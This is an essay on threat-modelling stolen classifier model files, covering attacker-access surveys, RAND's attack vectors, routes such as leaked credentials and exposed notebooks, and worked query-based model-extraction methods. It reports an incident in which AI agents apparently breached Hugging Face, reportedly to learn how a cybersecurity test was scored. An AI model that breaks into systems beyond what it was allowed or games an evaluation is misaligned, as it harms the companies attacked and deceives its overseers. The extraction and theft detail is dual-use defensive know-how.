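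Their scheme also connects the model to the machines around it by extending MulVAL, a program that works out what an intruder could reach in a network from its software flaws and settings. One of their rules marks a person as having read access to the model if the person is malicious, a model file is stored on a certain machine, and the person can read the file there. Another rule then adds knowledge of the model. The program can therefore automatically identify an ordinary mistake in file permissions as a threat to the classifier. The rule works only for copies that someone has entered into the program, so it depends on a complete inventory.

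For most reviews, it is practical to combine the access line from Bitton and colleagues with NIST's attack names and MITRE's intrusion stages.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

Many published attacks assume access that few outsiders have. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports an anonymous survey of 271 people who work on AI systems in industry, recruited between April and July 2023. It asked what a third party could reach in one of the respondent's projects. Of the respondents, 32.8 per cent let outsiders both submit inputs and see outputs, while 25.1 per cent gave outsiders no access to data, inputs, model or outputs. Only 4.1 per cent let outsiders reach the model itself and also submit inputs to it, which is the access a white-box evasion attack requires.

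The survey found a similar mismatch in the number of queries. The table below gives the share of respondents who allowed each number. The remaining 19.1 per cent did not answer.

| Queries an outsider can submit | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |

Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with 11 papers on black-box evasion. The attacks in eight of the papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that few respondents chose. Grosse and colleagues concluded that research often assumes too much access, although the conditions for all six types of attack they studied did occur in practice.

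The argument about queries is weaker than it looks, because a service that allows unlimited queries also allows 500, so the rows should be added together. In total, 44.4 per cent of respondents allowed some queries and 24.1 per cent allowed at least 1,000. More than half of the systems open to queries were therefore open to an attack of the size NIST describes as typical. The finding about white-box access is much stronger, since 75.5 per cent of respondents said third parties could not reach the model.

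*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and colleagues, studied a system that detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the study found a small number of inputs designed to fool the detector, and none of them used a published attack. The attackers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words. An owner who prepares only for gradient attacks could miss these simpler tricks.

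Eykholt and colleagues go further and argue that generous assumptions about the attacker's access have damaged research on defences. Reviewers expect a new defence to withstand an attacker who knows everything and can try as often as they like, but they don't require a paper on a new attack to explain how the attacker got that access. Their main example is a 2023 paper about a hospital system that flags suspicious access to patient records. The paper's attacker is a doctor or nurse who has the detection model and wants to open a record without raising an alarm. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would obtain a model that the IT department runs. They conclude that the attack would need help from technical staff, who could bypass the detector entirely.

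This last step does not always hold, because reading a model and controlling the system around it are different levels of access. An IT administrator may be able to switch the detector off. But an intruder who finds a copy of the model in a notebook folder or an old backup can read the file without having any control over the running service. That intruder can't bypass the detector, and so has good reason to prepare inputs that fool it. Most copies in a typical inventory are outside the production server, so a thief could plausibly be in this position. Eykholt and colleagues themselves describe how researchers found private source code and security credentials of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, on a misconfigured server. An attacker could have used them to download information about the model.

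A more basic limit for assume-breach planning is that the survey measured the access owners grant, which excludes access gained through a breach. The survey counts a company that keeps its model from all outsiders as safe from white-box evasion, but someone might still steal that model. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that respondents could report only on channels they knew about, and that the real threat may be higher. The 4.1 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how many owners could face an attacker who has the file.

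A risk calculation by Bitton and colleagues shows how much the premise can change. In their demonstration network, a customer can try to evade the classifier through ordinary queries. They give this a likelihood of 0.6 and an impact of 0.33, for a risk of about 0.20. An intruder can also break into the web server (likelihood 0.71), then into the database (0.61), and then corrupt the training data (0.35), with an impact of 0.66. The risk of the second route is

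0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.10,

so they recommend dealing with the queries first. Assuming that the intruder already controls the database sets the first two factors to 1. The risk becomes 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.23, and corrupting the training data moves to the top of the list. The likelihoods are standard values from a scoring system, so the narrow margin means little, but the order of priorities depends on whether the analyst counts the difficulty of breaking in.

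The reply to the survey does not justify every attack a researcher can imagine. Assuming a breach means skipping the steps by which the intruder got in, and a reviewer who doesn't write those steps down can end up assuming an attacker who has the model, the training data and full knowledge of the defence, and who cannot be caught. Eykholt and colleagues suggest asking what an attack requires, whether those requirements reveal a larger security problem, and whether that problem has a known solution. In an assume-breach review, the answers to these questions belong in the entry beside the assumed access, so that the owner can fix the password or permission that made it possible while also preparing for the theft.

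Neither side has good figures for how often attackers steal model files, and surveying owners would not produce them because some thefts go unnoticed. Until better evidence exists, an owner has good reason to keep two entries in the threat model for each important attack, one assuming the access outsiders actually have and the other assuming the attacker has a copy of the file.

### A threat-model entry for a content-moderation classifier

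This example uses an invented social media platform with a classifier that scores each post for harassment and removes those above a threshold. Users see only whether their post stays up. The platform allows each account 50 posts a day and releases a new version of the classifier every four weeks. The entry below assumes that an intruder has copied one version of the model file from a backup.

| Line | Entry |
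|---|---|
| Asset | The harassment classifier, as stored in the backup of the model registry |
| Attacker and aim | A group that wants its abusive posts to stay up |
| Foothold | A contractor's account with permission to read backups |
| How the foothold arises | A stolen password, on an account that has no need to read model files |
| Access level | One copied file, and use of the product through 20 ordinary accounts |
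| Knowledge of the defence | Knows the classifier, but not the removal threshold, the list of banned words or the rules for human review |
| Auxiliary data | Public posts from the platform, and no training data |
| Query budget | No limit on private trials, and 20 × 50 = 1,000 posts a day on the platform |
| Duration | One copy, on one night |
| What the owner can log | The reading of the backup and the finished posts, but none of the private trials |
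| Harm | Abusive posts stay up until a user reports them, measured in hours of visibility |
| Controls that no longer count | The limit on posts as a limit on trials, and the secrecy of the scores |
| Controls that still count | The list of banned words, human review and users' reports |
| Test | Give an internal tester the file and 20 accounts, and measure how long the tester's posts stay up |
| Fix for the foothold | Remove the contractor's permission to read backups of model files |

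The companion entry, which assumes no breach, would say "use of the product only" on the access line. The group would then have to run its trials as real posts, so the limit of 1,000 a day would count as a control again, as would any monitoring for series of similar posts.

The duration line needs particular care. If the platform backs up every night and the contractor's account stays open, the intruder has continuing read access and will get the next version of the classifier soon after its release. Replacing the model would then achieve little until the owner closes the account.

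## How a compromised environment leads to the model file

The intruder in the moderation example needed only one stolen password, because the contractor's account already had permission to read the backups. In many routes to a model file, someone similarly takes over an account or a machine and then uses its permissions. The entry for each route should record the condition that makes it possible, since the owner can often change it, and the trace it leaves, since that determines whether the owner finds out.

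| Route | Condition that allows it | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | A password or access key that works without a second check | A login and a download under a real employee's name |
| Over-broad cloud permissions | An account that can read storage it does not need | Reads by an account that seldom uses the model store, if anyone logs them |
| Exposed registry or notebook | A server that outsiders can reach with a weak password or none | Requests from unfamiliar addresses, if the server keeps an access log |
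| Flaw in serving or processing software | Software that runs code hidden in an input | Unexpected programs and outgoing connections on that machine |
| Insider | A job that includes reading the file | An authorised read that resembles ordinary work |
| Supplier | An outside company that holds the model, or whose code runs beside it | Often only entries in the supplier's own logs |
| Physical access | An unencrypted disk, backup or laptop within reach | A missing device, or a record of someone entering |
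| Side channel | A way to measure timing, power use or emissions while the model runs | Usually none |
| Model shipped on a device | An app that contains the model | None that reaches the owner |

### Standing access at Husky AI

On Embrace The Red, Rehberger describes one such route for his husky classifier, Husky AI, in which no step depends on machine learning. In his scenario, an attacker takes over an engineer's laptop, for instance with a deceptive e-mail, then uses the engineer's permanent login to the production server to read or alter the model file.

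The condition here is standing privilege, permission that an account holds all the time, whether or not its owner is using it. An engineer might need the production server for two of the 168 hours in a week, or about 1 per cent of the time. With a permanent login, a thief can also use the engineer's laptop to reach the server during the other 166 hours. Rehberger calls permanent identities on production machines "worrisome" and would rather grant temporary ones case by case, though he notes that building such a system takes engineering effort.

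Temporary access would not stop an intruder who stays on the laptop for a month, because they will still be there when the engineer next receives access. But an intruder in a hurry has to request access, and a colleague may notice a request that the engineer never made. With standing access, no request is needed, and the server records only the engineer's account connecting from their usual laptop.

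### Credentials, permissions and notebooks

IBM's security testers have followed longer routes through their clients' training systems. Brett Hawkins describes seven scenarios from this work, all of which rely on valid credentials. Testers find the credentials in shared folders, internal wikis, employees' workstations and public code repositories, or get them by deceiving staff.

In one scenario, the intruder starts with a deceptive e-mail, gains wider rights on the company's network and reaches a data scientist's workstation. The workstation holds a login for the company's cloud machine learning service. A notebook there contains, in plain text, the password for another server that tracks the company's models, and the intruder downloads a model from that server. The intruder used a genuine password at each system. The company could have stopped the attack at several points, most easily by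 keeping the password out of the notebook.

In two other scenarios, both on Amazon's machine learning platform, an attacker needed only read access to the model list and the file storage to steal a model. Replacing the model also required write access to the storage. Read-only access, which administrators often treat as the safe option, prevents an attacker from altering a file but not from copying a model, whose value lies in its contents.

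An intruder can use permission to change one system to gain read access to another. In another scenario, the intruder finds an access token for the company's code repository and alters a training project. An automated process fetches the new code and runs it on a cloud machine, which gives the intruder control of that machine and any credentials stored on it. A reviewer who lists only the accounts that can read the registry would therefore miss everyone who can edit the training code.

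The IBM researchers also looked for traces of model theft. On Amazon's platform, they search for a single account that lists the models, looks up the details of one and downloads files, all within 24 hours. A data scientist might do the same in routine work, so the pattern is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove theft. MLflow, a widely used program for tracking models, may keep no searchable record of the download unless its owner configures suitable logging when starting the server.

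### Flaws in the software around the model

Software flaws matter most where a program accepts material from strangers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion through such a program on 16 July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), the intruder submitted a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the upload-processing software to run code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then gained control of the underlying server, collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal groups of machines over a weekend.

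The first machine's only job was to process datasets. It was useful to the intruder because credentials could be reached from it, and an inventory of only the machines that hold a model file would have left it out. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, argues that companies focus on securing their applications and barely scrutinize the systems that take in data.

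Hugging Face's monitoring software connected several warning signs of this intrusion, and the company then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. A thief who already has a password for the model registry might need only one login and one download, leaving far fewer records.

### Insiders, suppliers and hardware

An insider does not need to break in because their job already gives them access to the model file. The owner's logs show an authorised read, so the theft stands out only if the time, the amount of data or the destination is unusual. The number of people who are allowed to read the file therefore matters more than the strength of their passwords.

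An attacker can reach the model file through a supplier in two ways. A company that hosts the model or stores its backups has a copy, which someone can steal without touching the owner's network. The evidence of that theft is in the supplier's logs, and the owner may learn of it only if a contract requires the supplier to report it. A software supplier has no copy, but its code may run on a machine that stores one.

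An attacker who steals an unencrypted disk or laptop gets the model file stored on it. A side-channel attack is harder because it requires expert work on the particular hardware. The attacker measures side effects of running the model, such as how long each step takes or how much power the machine draws, and infers the parameters from them. For most classifiers, a forgotten backup is a far more likely source of the file.

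### Models shipped inside apps

A company that puts a classifier in a phone app gives the model file to every customer. Encrypting the file offers limited protection, because the app has to decrypt the model before the phone can run it, and someone who controls the phone can copy it once it is decrypted.

The best-known measurement is *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), by Zhichuang Sun and colleagues, who examined 46,753 popular apps from US and Chinese app markets. Among the apps that used machine learning, 41 per cent did not protect their models, so anyone could take them from the installation package. The researchers then tried to extract models from apps that did protect them, and succeeded with 66 per cent of those apps using fairly simple methods. Many of the models were commercial products for tasks such as face recognition and reading bank cards.

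Those figures describe apps from several years ago, and protection may have improved since. But extraction still happens on someone else's phone, and the owner receives no record of it. The threat model should therefore list the access level as "one copied file" for any version of a classifier that has shipped in an app.

### RAND's list of routes and attackers

The most thorough public list of routes comes from Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the US research organisation RAND. It contains 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories:

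- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks
- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They kept an attack vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

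They also defined five levels of attacker, which they call operational capacities (OC).

| Level | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but existing access |
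| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The experts then helped rate how feasible each vector is at each level. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. The scores below cover eight of the vectors most relevant to a classifier.

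| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong configuration or security policy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Additional, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Existing flaws in machine learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
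| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Only three of the 38 vectors score as high as 3 for an amateur: deceiving staff, using exposed credentials and attacking software that the owner has not updated. An owner with a limited budget could reasonably defend against these first.

The scores are easy to misread. A score of 1 sounds like "impossible", but it covers anything up to 20 per cent for a single operation, and a popular target attracts many. If 20 amateurs each had an independent 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

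1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

A reviewer also should not multiply the scores along a chain of attacks, as if they were the separate likelihoods in Bitton and colleagues' network example. Nevo and colleagues asked the experts to consider whether the attacker could carry out any earlier attacks that a vector depends on, so multiplying the scores would count the difficulty of those attacks twice. A vector also counts as successful in these ratings if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it does not deliver the file.

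The report is about the largest language models, whose weights can fill terabytes. Its assumption that this size makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block fails for most classifiers. An image classifier with 25 million parameters, at four bytes each, takes up 100 megabytes. An intruder could send that out in seconds, and it would hardly show in a day's network traffic. Feasibility scores should perhaps be a little higher for a small model wherever the difficulty is getting the file out.

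The experts agreed fairly closely about ordinary digital attacks and about attackers up to OC3. They disagreed much more about spies, suppliers and physical intrusion, and their answers on side channels varied especially widely. The report also gives inconsistent counts of the attack vectors feasible only for states, with eight in its text, about a dozen in its summary and nine in its table of scores. These vectors include armed break-ins and placing an agent among job candidates, so the discrepancy matters little when protecting a model such as a spam filter.

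### What has changed since 2024

RAND revised the report in June 2024, adding acknowledgements, correcting the formatting and making one addition to the appendix on attack vectors. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is based on the highest of the report's five levels of protection.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, is the closest thing to an update of the vectors. It covers the techniques behind AI systems instead of their weights, and uses the same nine categories and five attacker levels. The researchers added six of its 44 vectors because ideas can leak in ways that files cannot, such as through a conversation or a glance at a screen. The twenty experts at the main workshop in May 2025 judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials and wrong configurations, because these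 attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

That finding should also apply to model files, since it concerns how companies handle passwords and settings. The stronger emphasis on loose talk should not apply, because an engineer can explain a training method in conversation but can't pass on 25 million parameters that way.

AI may also be making the 2024 scores obsolete. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to increasingly help attackers with few resources. The original table already marked seven vectors as likely to change very quickly: social engineering, password guessing and all five attacks specific to AI. The Hugging Face intrusion is early evidence for this. The company concluded, Help Net Security reports, that a system of AI agents carried it out in thousands of separate actions. OpenAI later found that its own agents were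 probably responsible (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). One case can't show how much the scores should change, but an owner who plans only for OC1 and OC2 would be wise to look at the OC3 column too.

### Thefts, leaks and demonstrations

The clearest public cases of loss are leaks that followed authorised sharing. RAND (2024) counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading AI model, and possibly a second, both involving language models. Meta was giving the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied for them when a copy appeared online in March 2023, so the most likely source is someone with legitimate access. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak of one of its models and blamed an employee of a customer that had received it early. Stronger defences around either company's servers would not have prevented a recipient from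 passing on a copy.

Hugging Face confirmed an intrusion but not the theft of a model file. The company reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. By 20 July it had found no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data or altered public models, but its investigation was still open. SC Media adds that the company promised to contact any customers or partners whose data might be affected. Neither account mentions private model files, so they don't show whether the intruder read any.

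Model files may not have been the target. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, which concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how a cybersecurity test was scored. But an intruder's motive is weak evidence of what they read along the way. A customer who kept a private classifier on the platform would have had good reason to write a threat-model entry for a copied model file while waiting for the company's assessment.

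In the IBM exercises and the phone-app study, testers and researchers took real models from real systems. These demonstrations prove that the conditions for theft exist outside the laboratory, but they don't show how often criminals exploit them. Similarly, researchers found source code and credentials on a misconfigured Clearview AI server, but this doesn't establish that a thief found them too.

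None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a private model file by an outside intruder, but that is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and a company that does notice may prefer not to announce it. Nevo and colleagues warn that known attacks are only a subset of those that take place. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

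### Ranking routes without incident rates

An owner's own history is not much help in estimating the probability of a theft. Suppose a company has gone five years without one. A yearly risk of 45 per cent would still produce such a record about one time in twenty, since

(1 − 0.45)^5 ≈ 0.05.

Even this calculation assumes that the company would have noticed every theft. If it would have noticed only half, a yearly risk of 90 per cent would fit the record equally well. Five years without a detected theft therefore rule out almost nothing, and a precise figure such as "2 per cent a year" would be a guess.

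An owner can still rank the routes. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tested their proposed protections, they compared the experts' ratings of what attackers could do with the experts' ratings of how well the protections would work, and called the result a gap score. An owner can adapt this by rating the control already in place from 1 to 5 and subtracting that rating from the feasibility score for the strongest attacker in the threat model. RAND's 2024 scores assume an average technology company with widely available security products, so a control that every such company has should be rated only 1, or the owner would count it twice.

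The table below does this for an invented company that plans for an OC3 attacker. The feasibility scores come from the 2024 report, and the control ratings are made up.

| Route | Feasibility | Control | Gap | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies left in notebook folders | 3 | 1 | 2 | None |
| Credentials in shared files | 4 | 2 | 2 | Logins |
| Bribed employee | 4 | 3 | 1 | Logged reads of the file |
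| Flaw in machine learning software | 4 | 4 | 0 | Alerts from the serving machine |
| Side channel | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

The first two routes tie, but the forgotten copies should come first because nobody would see a thief take one and deleting them takes little effort. The numbers are only rough judgements, so the owner should check whether small changes would alter the order. Changing a single rating by one point could bring the bribed employee level with the top two routes, but could not bring either of the last two rows level with them. The company can therefore leave side channels for later with some confidence, and shouldn't spend long arguing about the exact order of the first three.

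Assuming a breach changes the ranking again. If the review starts from a compromised laptop, the owner counts how many more things must go wrong before the intruder can read the file. If access is granted only temporarily, the intruder must still get a false request approved or wait for a real one. If backups are encrypted, the intruder must also find the key. Routes with the fewest remaining obstacles rank highest, and the gap score can break ties. Husky AI's production server would rank first because the engineer's standing access leaves no obstacle.

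## How a stolen file differs from a copy built through queries

An attacker who cannot reach any copy of the model file may still have an account on the service, and can try to build a substitute from its answers. This is called model extraction. If anyone with an account can rebuild the model this way, guarding the file may be wasted effort. Whether they can depends mostly on the size of the model and on how closely the attacker needs the copy to match it.

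### Accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate two ways of judging a copy. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the copy gives the correct label. Fidelity is the share for which it gives the same label as the original, right or wrong. If f(x) is the original's label for the input x, then

accuracy = P(copy(x) = correct label of x)

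fidelity = P(copy(x) = f(x))

Suppose a yes/no classifier is wrong on 50 of 1,000 test inputs. A copy that is wrong on a different 50 is just as accurate, at 95 per cent, but it disagrees with the original on 100 inputs, so its fidelity is 90 per cent. A competitor who wants to stop paying for the service cares about accuracy and would prefer a copy without the original's mistakes, while someone preparing to evade the classifier cares about fidelity because they hope to exploit those mistakes.

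The strictest goal for a copy built through queries is functional equivalence, matching the original on every possible input. Even an attacker who achieves this does not learn the exact numbers in the file. Many neural networks are built from ReLU neurons, which add a constant to the weighted sum of their inputs and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and its constant while halving its outgoing weights leaves every answer unchanged, so an attacker cannot tell the two versions apart through queries.

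### Four queries that reveal a whole classifier

The small classifier used earlier has the score s = 3a − 2b + c − 1. Suppose its service returns the probability p along with the label. The attacker can undo the last step of the calculation, since

s = ln(p/(1 − p)),

and then needs only four inputs.

| Input (a, b, c) | Probability returned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.881 | 2 |
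| (0, 1, 0) | 0.047 | −3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.500 | 0 |

The score at (0, 0, 0) is the constant, −1. Setting a to 1 raises the score from −1 to 2, so the weight of a is 3. The same subtraction gives −3 − (−1) = −2 for b and 0 − (−1) = 1 for c. The attacker now has every parameter, and the service has logged four ordinary queries.

A classifier of this type is called a logistic regression. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that d + 1 queries are enough to copy one with d inputs. Copying their yes/no models took 41 queries on average and at most 113. They also tested the attack on Amazon's and BigML's online prediction services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a handwritten-digit classifier on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost 7 cents. The copy agreed with the original on every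 input they tried.

Rounding the probabilities gives limited protection. If the service rounds to two decimal places, the four answers become 0.27, 0.88, 0.05 and 0.50, and the attacker calculates the score as roughly 2.99a − 1.95b + 0.99c − 0.99. This copy still gives the right labels for both the original and altered inputs in the earlier adversarial example. Rounding to one decimal place turns the third answer into 0.0. The attacker can't calculate a score from that, so they would have to choose an input closer to the threshold. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests on models with several labels, rounding to four or five places had no effect. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone.

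If the system returns only labels, the attacker has to search for the points where the label changes. With b and c at 0, the label is "no" at a = 0 and "yes" at a = 1, and testing the midpoint ten times locates the change to within about 0.001 of a = 1/3. Repeating the search with b at 0.5 and c at 0, then with b at 0 and c at 0.5, puts the change near 2/3 and 1/6. After 36 queries, the attacker can work out the ratios between the parameters, 3 : −2 : 1 : −1. The overall scale stays unknown because 6a − 4b + 2c − 2 gives the same labels, but an attacker who only wants the labels doesn't need it. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average for this kind of search, 50 times as many as with probabilities.

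### Copying a larger model by training

To copy a larger network, the attacker usually collects inputs, has the service label them and trains a new model on the results. Jagielski and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images. The classifier ranked the correct label among its top five for 97.2 per cent of test images. The researchers had it label 1.3 million public images and trained a copy that reached 94.3 per cent on the same measure. But those images already had public labels, and a model trained on those labels reached 93.7 per cent, so the queries added only about half a percentage point. Queries would help more if the attacker's images had no labels.

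The researchers also measured how closely a trained copy could match the original under ideal conditions. They repeatedly trained copies of a clothing-image classifier, using the same data and method each time. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4 per cent of ordinary test images, 67.1 per cent of adversarial examples and 60.2 per cent of random inputs. Training starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order. Fixing both raised agreement on the test images to only 93.7 per cent, because calculations on graphics processors vary slightly between runs.

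*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites the 93.4 per cent as the maximum reached in that study, but it is not a general limit. Jagielski and colleagues reached 97.6 per cent with 4,000 queries to a classifier of house numbers, though they gave the attacker the original's training images without the labels. Trained copies differ most from the original on unusual inputs, which are the ones an evader works with, while a copied file matches the original on those inputs too.

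### Calculating the parameters of a neural network

A more exact method uses the fact that a ReLU network is made of straight pieces joined at bends. Take a network with a single neuron:

f(x, y) = 5 × max(0, 2x − 3y − 1)

While 2x − 3y − 1 is negative, the output is flat. When it is positive, the slope is 10 in the x direction and −15 in the y direction. The attacker sends closely spaced queries on both sides of the bend, measures the change in slope, and learns that the incoming weights are in the ratio 2 : −3. The position of the bend gives the constant. The attacker cannot tell how the slopes are split between the incoming weights and the outgoing 5, but any split with the same product behaves identically. In a network with many neurons, the attacker has to find a bend for each one, then run further tests to learn which side of the bend the neuron is active on.

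Jagielski and colleagues used this method on networks with one hidden layer (one layer of neurons between input and output). *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended it to deeper networks by treating extraction as code-breaking, with the parameters as the secret key. Both attacks relied on raw scores with 64-bit precision, or about 16 significant digits. For the 2020 attack, the attacker also had to know the architecture and be allowed to submit any input.

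Jagielski and colleagues explain why depth makes these attacks harder. A bend may come from any layer, the attacker has only indirect control over what reaches the later neurons, and a small error in one layer spoils the measurements in the next. Until 2025, these attacks could not recover weights beyond the third hidden layer, according to *Navigating the Deep* (2025). Its improved method went deeper, but limited numerical precision was still the main obstacle to a complete attack. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) has since removed the need to know the architecture, so an owner shouldn't rely on keeping it secret.

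*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) challenged the view, held by several researchers, that returning only labels defends against functionally equivalent copies. Carlini and others proposed a much faster label-only attack in 2025. Akira Ito, Takayuki Miura and Yosuke Todo objected in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that this attack assumed neurons switch on and off equally often. Neurons that are always on can make it fail. The three researchers described both the attack and their own remedy as entirely theoretical.

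In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) copied trained networks using only the labels the networks returned. The networks were small, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98 per cent of random inputs, but this doesn't directly show how well they would match on real pictures.

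*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network from the 1990s. Those layers detect local patterns in an image and contain about 2,550 weights. The table compares this result with earlier ones.

| Source | Model | Answers used | Queries | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
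| Tramèr and colleagues | Network with 2,225 parameters | Probabilities | 11,125 | 99.96% of test labels |
| Jagielski and colleagues | One hidden layer, 100,000 parameters | Raw scores | 1.2 million | 99.98% of test labels |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | One hidden layer, 100,480 parameters | Raw scores | 3 million | Output error of at most about 0.00000003 |
| Chen and colleagues | Convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | Labels | 2.1 billion | Weight error of at most about 0.00000000001 |

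The rows are not a ranking. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) does not rank extraction methods across papers, because their experiments differ in too many ways, such as the precision of the answers and the data the attacker starts with. The last row works out at more than 800,000 queries per weight. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, all the queries in that row would cost about $209,000. Sent one after another at a tenth of a second each, they would take more than six years.

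### Language models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used queries to recover the final layer of two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 each. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next piece of text. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they found the size of the internal state and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. The attacks did not recover the other layers, which a stolen model file would contain.

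Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's responses, is a more practical way to copy a language model's abilities. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the current threat, in which an attacker collects responses through many accounts, to earlier research on classifiers. Counting queries is a poor way to judge the danger. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested four attacks with budgets of up to 10,000 queries and found that more queries did not reliably produce a more capable copy. One attack, Model Leeching, did much worse with 10,000 queries than with 1,000.

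### Defences against extraction

A model's owner can try to limit copying through queries by reducing what each answer reveals or by spotting anyone who is collecting answers. Some services add noise to every set of probabilities. The noise usually leaves the top label unchanged so that honest customers aren't misled, but an attacker can then ignore the probabilities and train on the label. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a label-only attack whose copies reached about 93 per cent of the original's performance on two common datasets of small images.

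How well a service can detect copying through queries depends on what the attacker sends. PRADA, an earlier detector, checks whether the distances between an account's queries follow a bell curve. This works when the attacker mixes real images with artificially altered ones, but Mei and colleagues found that it barely distinguished honest users from an attacker who sent ordinary pictures from another collection. Their detector compares each account's recent queries with the training data, and the service gives random labels to accounts that look suspicious. They report strong protection with little disruption to honest users.

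The detector is based on the assumption that honest queries resemble the training data more than an attacker's do. This is reasonable when the attacker is a competitor who lacks suitable images. It would probably fail for the content-moderation classifier described earlier, because the group trying to keep its abusive posts online would submit real abusive posts, much like those the platform trained on. The detector could also cause an honest customer with unusual pictures to receive random labels, which would be unacceptable in a medical system.

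Owners can also train a network to resist extraction. Kurian and Aysu presented *Train to Defend* as the first defence against the code-breaking attacks, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) reports a way around it. In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) reviewed more than 100 papers on model stealing and concluded that attackers can evade many defences and that others work only under specific conditions.

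### What a file adds to queries

An attacker can also run a good extracted copy privately and compute its gradients, so some advantages of a stolen file are matters of degree.

| | Copied file | Copy built through queries |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Exact | Nearly exact for simple models, approximate for most deep ones |
| Intermediate activations and gradients | The original's | The copy's, which may differ |
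| Private runs | Unlimited from the start | Unlimited, but only once the copy is finished |
| Filters and account bans | Do not apply | Apply while the attacker collects answers |
| Further training | Starts from the original | Starts from an approximation |
| Rare behaviour | Included | Missing unless a query happens to trigger it |
| Version | Whichever one the thief found, perhaps an old backup | The one in service |

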